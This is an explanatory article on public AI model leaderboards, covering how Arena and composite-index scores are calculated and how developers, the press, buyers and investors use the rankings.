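# Public Rankings of AI Models as Marketing, and Their Effect on Training

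## What is a public model ranking, and how is it computed?

A public ranking of AI models, or leaderboard, is a published list that orders rival models by score. Most ranked models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers release new ones every few weeks, and buyers and journalists rarely have time to try them all, so they compare models largely by their scores. Some rankings report results on a fixed test, others count the votes of users who compare two answers, and composite indexes combine many tests into a single number.

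### Fixed benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A tester gives every model the same tasks, marks the answers and ranks the models by the share they got right. A program may mark the answers, for example by checking whether code runs, or another language model may compare each answer with a list of criteria. A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so one run is not enough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and plots the average with a margin of one standard error on either side. It also notes that testers often omit the exact prompt and settings, which makes it hard to explain why two published scores for the same model differ.

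A fixed test no longer distinguishes the leading models once they all answer nearly every question correctly. At the launch of CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, seven leading models solved 30 of them on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, scores only the other 40. A high score may also reflect memory if the questions and their answers appeared in the text a model learned from, a problem researchers call contamination. The education company DeepLearning.AI lists both problems in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, along with the tuning of models to particular tests.

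### Votes

Arena ranks models by visitors' votes rather than against an answer key. The site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, later went by LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal do not count, and neither do votes from the mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves. On 22 November 2026, the main text table ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes, and Arena (2026) headed it with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Separate tables cover web development, images, video and search. The company runs all of these tables and also sells evaluations to some of the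 developers it ranks.

The votes record preference, and no one checks whether the winning answer was correct unless the voter does. But visitors keep bringing new prompts, which makes the test much harder to memorise. Some prompts are repeated, though. Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues found in *WebDev Arena* that a large share of the votes on Arena's web-development section came from visitors who had clicked a sample prompt on the main screen. Removing the duplicates cut the number of votes from 103,096 to 61,473 but hardly changed the order of the models.

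### From votes to scores

A raw count of wins would mislead, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead fits a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one number, here the Arena score, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends on nothing but the gap between their scores:

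chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where gap = A's score − B's score

With no gap, 10^0 is 1 and the chance of winning is one half. A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The 400 in the formula is a convention from chess ratings. The general level of the scores is also a convention, since adding 500 to every model's score changes no prediction, so a score of 1527 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

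To find the scores, a program starts with a guess and compares the results it predicts with the actual results. It raises a model's score if the model won more often than predicted against the opponents it faced, and lowers the score if the model won less often. Each adjustment changes the predictions for other models, so the program repeats the process until no further change would make the recorded votes more probable. The company, then called LMArena, published the code that computes the scores in its tables, and anyone can run it on the votes the company has released.

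Arena adopted the Bradley–Terry method in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan (2025). The method is closely related to Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Bradley–Terry instead treats all the votes as one batch. Vichare and colleagues note that this does no harm because a language model stays the same over time, whereas a chess player's skill may change.

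Gaps in score add up. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A should win 76% of the votes against C, even if the two have never been compared directly. This is useful with 427 models and some 91,000 possible pairs, but it relies on the strong assumption that strength is a single quantity. Vichare and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the lowest models at building games and much better in other categories. A single score averages over such differences, weighted by how many prompts visitors happened to submit in each category.

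*AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IThome (IT之家), printed Arena's text table on 23 November 2026. The table below shows some of its rows and adds a last column calculated from the formula.

| Rank | Model | Arena score | Votes | Carbon's expected share against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51% |
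| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 53% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 54% |

Take Carbon and Argon. The gap is 7 points, 10^(−7/400) is 0.961, and 1/1.961 is 51%. Against Fable 5.2 the gap is 24 points and the answer is 53%. So the model in first place beats the one in seventh about 53 times in a hundred, which few users would notice in a week of chatting. (The formula has no room for ties, and Vichare and colleagues counted about a third of Arena's votes as ties or "both bad". The usual repair gives each side half a win.)

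### Confidence intervals and ties

The figure after the ± sign marks a 95% confidence interval. A different week's visitors would have produced slightly different scores, and the interval indicates how large that chance variation might be. If Arena repeated the whole process many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that unlimited voting would produce. More votes narrow the interval, but halving its width takes roughly four times as many. Claude Opus 4.6, with 84,188 votes, had ±3, while Carbon had ±10.

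Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537 and Argon's from 1515 to 1525. Carbon's lead is 7 points, plus or minus about 11 if the two errors are independent, so we can't tell from the votes which model is ahead. Fable 5.2's interval, 1494 to 1512, is entirely below Carbon's, so Carbon's small lead over it is probably real.

Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank to show how uncertain it is. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose score intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals have an upper end above its lower end. On the rounded November figures, Carbon could be anywhere from first to third, and Fable 5.2 is third at best. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, so these two count as tied even though their score intervals do not touch. A difference of one place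 deserves little weight in any case, since Arena's own page of 22 November listed Fable 5.2 eighth with a score of 1502, while IThome's copy listed it seventh with 1503.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in the votes. It leaves out the bias from testing many versions of a model and publishing the best score (the winner's curse). It also leaves out any advantage from length and formatting, which Arena tries to remove with "style control". Uneven vote counts can also distort the rankings. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons; otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Arena's published code reweights the votes to treat models with fewer votes fairly, which matters for a top-ranked model with 4,262 votes.

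### Composite indexes

Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each. Four of the tests count for 15% each. In AA-Briefcase, models work on business projects with thousands of files. In FrontierCode, they must make changes to real software that its maintainers would accept. In Terminal-Bench-Science, they carry out research tasks at a computer's command line, and in AA-Omniscience, they answer 3,000 factual questions and are penalised for wrong guesses.

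The results depend on the choice of those tests and weights. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October 2026, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download, or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests, and five other models led the remaining six between them, so different weights could well have produced a different winner. The company now bases 60% of the index on private tests or held-out answers. Cognition, which made FrontierCode, keeps its tasks private to avoid contamination.

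Epoch AI combines more tests, 41 of them by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*, and does it by another route. Few models have taken every test, and a plain average would reward those that sat the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore estimates how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is, a technique from school examinations that Ho and colleagues adapted in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

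expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve again, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. Two of the component tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval.

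### Why two rankings can have different winners

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the index on 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Gemini 4 Carbon behind them with a score of 60. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Fable's score as 65, the highest of 74 models. Six days later, Arena's text table had Carbon first, Fable 5.2 seventh, and no OpenAI model in the top ten.

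The reversal probably comes from the difference in tasks, since a model can be the best at long jobs but only one of the best at conversation. Fable 5.2 needed about 44 minutes for an average task on the index, while a visitor to Arena's text table asks an everyday question and judges the reply by reading it. Reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model works before it answers, does not explain the reversal, because both rankings used Fable 5.2 at its maximum and Carbon at "high".

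Arena's other tables support this reading. In web development, where visitors try out two working pages, IT之家 reports Fable 5.2 in first place with 1824 and Carbon in fourth with 1769, a gap that should give Fable 58% of the votes between the two. Fable 5.2 also led the table for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. So when a similar voting method is used for different tasks, its ranking moves closer to that of Artificial Analysis. The kind of task is the most likely explanation, though the people who vote on web pages may also differ from those who come to chat.

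First place also changes quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index on 27 October with 58 points. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) listed Carbon at 59, and by mid-November Fable 5.2 had passed both. With so many lists and such frequent changes, a company with a good model can often find a list that ranks it first.

### How a rank might reach training

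A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including its tone, its length and what it refuses. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Like Arena's ranking, reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, so both use the same kind of data. The developer also makes several variants of the model with different data or settings and picks one to release. According to Arena, some variants appear on its site under code names before release.

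Developers who train a model or choose among its variants with one test in mind risk overfitting, where the model improves more on that test than on new tasks of the kind the test represents. A pupil who memorizes last year's exam has overfitted to it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops measuring well once it is used as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its application to AI rankings is a hypothesis that could be wrong. It predicts that when developers train for rank, their models' scores rise by more than their performance on new tasks. If the gains carry over in full, training for rank is an indirect way of building better models.

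Public rankings may create a feedback loop in which a high rank brings publicity, and publicity brings customers and investors. Their money would then give the developer a reason to train for a high rank, which would raise the rank of the next model. Each step needs its own evidence, because a company that ignored the rankings and built better models would also rise in them and win customers.

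## How do AI companies and the press use rankings?

News of a high rank spreads in much the same way at many launches. The developer tests an unreleased model under a code name, and users speculate about who made it. A ranking site then publishes a score, which the developer cites in its announcement and news outlets repeat in their headlines.

### From code name to headline

AI companies sometimes put models on Arena before releasing them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had prototypes there months before its R1 model drew attention from Western media in early 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, entered an early version of Grok 3 as "chocolate", and OpenAI entered GPT-5 as "summit". When a strong model appears anonymously, people try to guess who made it. In August 2025 an image editor called "Nano Banana" appeared on Arena, and Business Insider ran a story asking whether Google was behind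 it. Google released the model a week later as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but the joke name was so popular that Google adopted it for the product. Publicity may not be the main purpose of these previews, since developers can also use the votes to see how people like a model before committing to a release.

A ranking company that gets early access to a model can publish its score on launch day, while reporters are writing their stories. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that Claude Fable 5.1 led its Intelligence Index with 66 points, and said it had supported Anthropic with a pre-release evaluation. The finance site 24/7 Wall St. turned the post into a headline, *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Artificial Analysis also sells help with launches. Its report on the third quarter of 2025 advertised "AI Launch Support" that included performance metrics, "brand assets,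 and independent validation" (Artificial Analysis, 2025). This advertisement doesn't show that Anthropic paid for the Fable 5.1 evaluation or that the score was wrong.

The developers then cite the results. In a June 2026 talk, transcribed in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron gave examples from three successive weeks. He said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had cited Artificial Analysis's results at the release of Nemotron 3 Ultra, as had Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Sundar Pichai for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Cameron has an interest in saying this, but the examples are specific and easy to check.

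Some launch pages show rivals ahead. When xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it published a table comparing four models on ten benchmarks, with the best score on each in bold. A blogger who had expected cherry-picking found that rivals held seven of the ten bold scores (Onyx Digital Intelligence, *The table was honest*, 2026).

### Which first place?

A company that wants to call its model number one has several choices to make, none of which requires it to say anything false.

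A company can choose which ranking to cite. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index but second to Claude Opus 5.5 on the same company's index of coding agents. It also came second, again narrowly behind Opus 5.5, on a new benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to HelenTech's *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位。1 タスクあたりのコストは 16 ドル強*. Narrower categories give more models a chance to win. In November, Fable 5.2 made a headline for leading a test of 55 tasks, all about building interactive 3D scenes.

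Another choice is which rivals to count. On 20 April 2026 Artificial Analysis named Kimi K2.6 "the new leading open weights model", and three days later it named GPT-5.5 "the new leading AI model". Both could be true, because the first title left out every model whose files are not public. Counting companies instead of models also shortens the list, because a company with several strong models takes up only one place. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) presented the new model as Google's return to the "top three labs".

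Settings can matter more than the choice of model. Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, at 58 with maximum reasoning effort and at 35 with low effort, which cost a tenth as much per task. The low-effort score was one point below that of the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. More effort can also lower a score. Gemini 4 Neon got 33.4% on GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents, at its "high" setting and 28.0% at the more expensive "xhigh", according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A developer that picks the best setting for each test can publish a set of scores that no single setting would produce.

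A claim of first place can go out of date quickly. Fable 5.1 led the Intelligence Index for only three weeks before Artificial Analysis announced Opus 5.5 as the new leader on 22 September, and the leader changed twice more by mid-November. Old launch posts stay online with their claims of first place, and their scores may no longer be comparable with current ones. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a score of 57 for that model. On the version of the index in use at the end of September, the same model scored 30, because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder ones. When it introduced version 4.2 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back changes to keep the index stable through recent major releases.

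### The Grok 3 chart

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 and advertised it as the "world's smartest AI". Part of the evidence was a chart of results on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini both stood above o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model. An OpenAI employee objected on X that the chart compared different things. The table gives the scores from Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025).

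| Model | First try | Most frequent of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | left off xAI's chart |

For its highest scores, xAI had each of its models answer every question 64 times and graded only the most frequent answer, a method known as "consensus at 64", or cons@64. The chart showed only a first-try score for OpenAI's model. On first tries alone, the order is reversed, with o3-mini-high at the top and Grok 3 at the bottom. Tech Edition (2025) reports that Grok 3's first-try score was also slightly below that of OpenAI's older o1 at medium effort.

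Voting pushes a model's score on each question towards full marks or zero, so the total rises when the right answer is usually the most common one. Suppose a model gets a question right on 30% of its tries, and no single wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time. In 64 tries, the right answer will appear about 19 times and each wrong one about 6 times or fewer, so the right answer nearly always wins the vote. The average score on that question rises from 0.3 to almost 1. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer on 40% of its tries, the right answer will win only about one in six such votes, and the average score falls. For Grok 3, voting added 16 points. It takes 64 times as many runs, and a customer who asks a question once gets only the model's first-try accuracy.

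xAI's Igor Babuschkin called the accusation "completely wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", as quoted in LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*. He had a point, in that OpenAI had published charts of this kind too. But OpenAI's charts mainly compared its own models with one another, as Tech Edition notes, and his reply doesn't explain the missing score. Voting is a legitimate way to use a model. The trouble was that xAI gave both figures for its own models and one for its rival's. An independent researcher later drew a fuller chart with the 64-answer score of nearly every model, which is what readers had needed in the first place.

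### A first place that few people could use

On 28 October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Carbon as Google's strongest model. The same day, Artificial Analysis called it "the new #1" on the Intelligence Index, one point ahead of Opus 5.5. Carbon led four of the nine tests, but none of the coding tests, and it trailed several rivals on long business projects. According to the announcement, Google was rolling the model out to selected users, and it was not yet available to the public.

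The next day, the Apple news site iClarified ran the headline *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026), and specified in the line below it that access was "initially limited to selected cyber defenders". Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 the day before, and Artificial Analysis ranked that model first, so the period when Carbon was number one was almost exactly the period when ordinary customers could not use it.

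Google may have given defenders early access as a precaution rather than as marketing. It described Carbon as especially strong in cybersecurity, which would make the model useful to attackers too, so giving defenders a head start was reasonable. Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index only the day before, but there is little sign that the rebuild favoured Google. Argon, Google's previous model, tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the old version and trailed it by 50 to 57 on the new one. Still, Google got the publicity of first place when few outsiders could try the model and disagree.

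### How news outlets report ranks

Headlines lose some of the detail in rankings. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* on the hardware site Tom's Hardware, was careful to describe Carbon as "narrowly beating Claude Opus 5.5" and to attribute the result to benchmarks. The same headline called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, or make up an answer, but Artificial Analysis had measured a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, which put Carbon second.

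Two outlets covered the release of Fable 5.2 very differently. The title of ifanr's *刚刚，Claude Fable 5.2 登顶世界第一，一夜斩杀 Opus 5.5* (2026) translates roughly as "Just now, Claude Fable 5.2 reached number one in the world, slaying Opus 5.5 overnight". LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had returned to the top of the rankings, but told its readers, who buy software for French companies, that the model was very expensive and worth using only at high effort. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) went further and printed the confidence intervals. Fable's ran from 1,246 to 1,297 and runner-up Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 1,176 to 1,232, so that lead is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

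The weekly tables in Chinese technology news are among the most careful press reports on rankings. IT之家 publishes Arena's rankings on Mondays, listing each leading model's confidence interval, number of votes and price. The tables carry a standing note (for example, in IT之家 on 7 September 2026) that votes reflect users' preferences rather than absolute ability, that scores from different tables are not comparable, and that models count as tied if the gap between their scores is within the margin of error.

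The headlines above these tables are less cautious. On 16 November, IT之家 announced in a headline that Carbon had stormed to the top on its debut, but explained in the second paragraph that Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon was within the margin of error and that it ranked the two joint first. Its headline in July was that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had entered the overall top ten for the first time and led the table for web development. IT之家 listed Kimi K3 ninth in the overall table with 1486 ± 11, level with the models in eighth and tenth place. Under Arena's rule for rank spreads, Kimi K3 could have ranked anywhere from fourth to eighteenth, or lower. The model was in the top ten of the printed list, but 3,024 votes were too few to establish that it belonged there.

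Other journalists have grown sceptical of rankings in general. When Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had invested, started a ranking to compete with the leading one, the tech newsletter Platformer headlined its story *How leaderboards lost their spot as the best way to judge AI*. Even so, coverage of model launches has continued to cite ranks regularly through 2026.

### Rankings as a check on companies

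The press has good reason to report rankings, because few newsrooms can test a model on thousands of questions. Without outside rankings, they would have little to compare with a company's own claims about its model.

Musk called Grok 4 "the smartest AI in the world" at its launch in July 2025. Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Elon Musk Said Grok 4 Was the “Smartest AI in the World”*, concluded that the model fell short of this claim because it was tied for third on Arena, behind models from Google and OpenAI. Scientific American found support for the claim in other rankings. Artificial Analysis had Grok 4 in first place, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was the best publicly available model on two versions of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both reports were accurate, but "smartest" is so vague that a reporter who consults only one ranking can confirm or refute the claim depending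 on which ranking they use.

An outside test checks a company's claim much better when the claim is specific. Scientific American reported that xAI took its ARC-AGI results to the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, and that the foundation then tested Grok 4 itself.

Such tests sometimes contradict the company. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model the following April and got about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* for the technology site TechRepublic. At least part of the gap probably arose because the models were different. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat, and that every released version was smaller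 than the one it had tested. Reporters had encountered the same problem earlier that month, when Meta's Arena entry for Llama 4 turned out not to be the model Meta had released.

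## Do rankings sway buyers and investors?

Corporate buyers say they use rankings, mostly to decide which models to try. Their final choice seems to depend more on their own tests, price, security, and existing suppliers. There is less evidence about investors. Companies quote their ranks to shareholders, but that doesn't show that shareholders care about them.

### Rankings as a shortlist

In May 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that these companies increasingly used external benchmarks, including Arena, as an "initial filter". They compare this to the Magic Quadrant, a chart from the research firm Gartner that sorts software suppliers into leaders and lesser players. Purchasing departments have long used it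 to decide which suppliers to consider. One buyer said that the company "definitely" looked at external benchmarks, but that it was hard to pick a model without trying it and hearing from employees.

a16z had a stake in the answer. It had co-led a large funding round for Arena a few weeks before it published the survey, so it had a reason to describe Arena as something that serious buyers consult. The claim is a modest one, though, and the buyer's remark about needing trials does Arena no favours.

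A public ranking used to make a shortlist can strongly affect what buyers choose, even if they distrust it. Suppose a bank has time to try four models and takes the top four from a public list. The bank chooses among them using its own tests, but it never tests the fifth model, even if that model would do the bank's work best. The bank could still truthfully say that it decided by internal testing. If many buyers work this way, a developer gains most by getting onto the shortlist and little by moving from third place to first. Entering the top ten, as Kimi K3 did in July 2026, might then be worth more than a 7-point lead at the top.

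Commentators in Fortune (2025) argued that public rankings often distract businesses from what they need. They advised executives to rely less on these rankings and to test models on realistic data from their own work, but considered coding benchmarks useful to companies with coding products.

### What an in-house test costs

That advice is expensive to follow. Suppose model A completes 80% of a company's tasks and model B completes 85%. The gap is worth knowing about, since B fails a quarter less often. The company gives each model its own random sample of n tasks. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting this one. The usual formula is:

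n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.80)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket, which comes to 0.2875, measures how much single results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the company needs about four times as many tasks to detect a gap half the size. Here n is about 900 tasks per model, or 1,800 answers to mark, which would take 300 hours at ten minutes each.

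With only 100 tasks per model, the company would detect the difference about 15% of the time, and the worse model would score higher about as often. Giving both models the same tasks helps, because a hard task then counts against both. If one model succeeds and the other fails on 15% of the tasks, about 460 tasks are enough. Large gaps take far fewer tasks to detect. About 80 per model are enough to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 80%.

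A small firm can weed out a weak model with its own tests but can't easily tell the leading ones apart. Public rankings are free to look up and more precise, because they draw on thousands of votes or test questions, but they measure performance on other tasks. A firm that wants a model to handle insurance claims therefore has to choose between its own noisy test on claims and a precise ranking based on something else.

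### How eight researchers choose

Academic researchers, too, often know enough to distrust a ranking but lack the money for large tests. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight of them for *The Trust Paradox* (2026). They found the five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers through the University of Waterloo's computer science department and by word of mouth.

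Seven of the eight participants chose models mainly on the advice of people they trusted, and one estimated that 90% of their use came from recommendations. Five considered cost. Only three used rankings as a filter, and five had known little or nothing about rankings before the study.

Sadeghi and colleagues describe a paradox in which all eight interviewees distrusted rankings but kept using them. Their own counts don't quite support this, because they recorded sceptical use for only six people, and one researcher had never looked at a ranking. All eight also preferred rankings based on votes to fixed tests, but the interviewers had shown them a picture comparing the two kinds, and at least one had never come across a ranking before.

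All three interviewees in natural language processing, the field that studies language models, felt pressure to compare their methods with the best available because the reviewers of their papers expected it. Those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. A ranking can therefore influence researchers who never look at it, either because a reviewer demands a comparison or because a colleague recommends a model they found on a ranking. Eight interviews are enough to show that this happens, but too few to estimate how many people choose a model this way.

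### Does a high rank go with high sales?

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) write in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that "leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption", but the only source they cite for this doesn't support it. That source, *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reviews the tasks on which researchers test models, 46 popular benchmarks, and the ways of marking the answers. It includes Arena among the benchmarks, but it gives no figures on sales, market shares or customers, and doesn't discuss whether ranks affect any of these.

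Sadeghi and colleagues similarly claim that companies often rely on ranking sites when they choose a model. They cite four papers, at least three of which are about how to compute rankings or how easily the results change. Neither research team's findings depend on the claim, but citations like these can make a plausible guess look like an established fact.

A proper test would start from market shares, but the available surveys disagree on who is ahead. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in summer 2025. Menlo's annual report on AI in business, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), came out that December and drew on a larger survey of about 500 US decision-makers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at very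 large companies, conducted for a16z, which has invested in OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal and the software site SaaStr reported a fourth set of figures from Enterprise Technology Research, which polls technology buyers.

| Survey | Respondents | Pollster's stake | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, July 2025 | 150 | Anthropic | Share of use | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% |
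| Tully and colleagues, December 2025 | about 500 | Anthropic | Share of spending | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 | OpenAI | Companies with the models in production | OpenAI 78%, Anthropic 44% |
| Enterprise Technology Research, in SaaStr, March 2026 | about 500 | – | Companies using the models and planning to continue | OpenAI 56%, Claude 48%, Gemini 40% |

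Each venture capital firm found that a company it had invested in ranked first. This could have happened without either firm cheating, because they measured different things. Menlo estimated use and spending through programming interfaces, which let software call a model directly, and it included startups. a16z surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and left out startups that make AI coding tools, which are heavy users of Claude. a16z's headline figure counted companies rather than spending, though OpenAI also came first on its spending measure, with about 56%. Whether rank appears to follow sales may therefore depend on which firm's figures are used.

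Menlo's December figures are poor evidence that ranks don't matter. They put Google's share of corporate spending at about half of Anthropic's, even though Google's Gemini 3 Pro led most of the major tests on Google's own model card, a document describing a model and its results. But Google released the model in mid-November 2025, and Menlo published its estimate for the whole year about three weeks later, before the model could have won many corporate contracts.

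Ranks and sales match much more closely in coding. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 still led on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, which was the exception on Google's model card. Tully and colleagues credit Anthropic with "an almost unparalleled 18 months" at the top of the coding rankings, and estimate that it had 54% of the coding market and OpenAI had 21%. This correlation has several possible explanations. Buyers may have chosen Claude because of its rank. But programmers who tried Claude and liked its code would have paid for it without a published ranking, and the same coding ability would have put it first on the tests. Sales can also raise a later rank by funding the next model.

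Near-ties would allow a better test. When two models are within the margin of error, chance partly determines which is listed first. Over many such pairs, the models listed first should be hardly any better than those listed second, so a consistent difference in sales would come mostly from the rank itself. Arena's tables contain plenty of near-ties, but a researcher would also need weekly sales figures for individual models, which companies have little reason to share.

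### Price, habit and existing suppliers

Buyers' stated reasons for their choices differed between two Menlo Ventures surveys. In the 2024 survey, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2024), companies that moved to a new model most often mentioned security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%). In the mid-2025 survey, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, 61% named performance, 36% price, and 22% security and compliance. Menlo concluded that companies change models for performance rather than price.

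a16z heard nearly the opposite at about the same time. Security and cost had gained ground on accuracy, Wang and colleagues reported in 2025, and one executive thought that every model was now good enough for most tasks, so price counted for more. The two firms may have reached different people. Menlo surveyed technical staff who were building AI applications, and they have to make the thing work. a16z surveyed chief information officers, who have to pay for it.

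Price and performance are also hard to separate. In July 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), about six times as much as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $4.25. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains that customers might pay more because the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, which depends mostly on how many steps the model takes and how often it fails.

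Even a buyer who cares only about cost has good reason to want to know success rates. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while an expensive one costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time. An employee spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, and the model tries again after a failure. A finished task then costs an average of $5.50 / 0.6 = $9.17 with the cheap model and $8 / 0.9 = $8.89 with the expensive one, so the buyer should choose the model that is six times the price. If checking cost $1 instead, the cheap model would cost less per finished task, at $2.50 against $4.44.

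Few companies change AI supplier. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, 11% had done so in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. Upgrades can happen fast. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share on the older Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83% to 16%. The company in first place on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index changed three times in about two months in the autumn of 2026. If companies still change supplier as rarely as they did in 2025, most of them can't be switching whenever a new company takes first place.

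This is partly because switching models takes work. One executive told a16z that the company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models, with pages of instructions for its agents. In a process with many steps, changing the model at one step can disrupt every later step.

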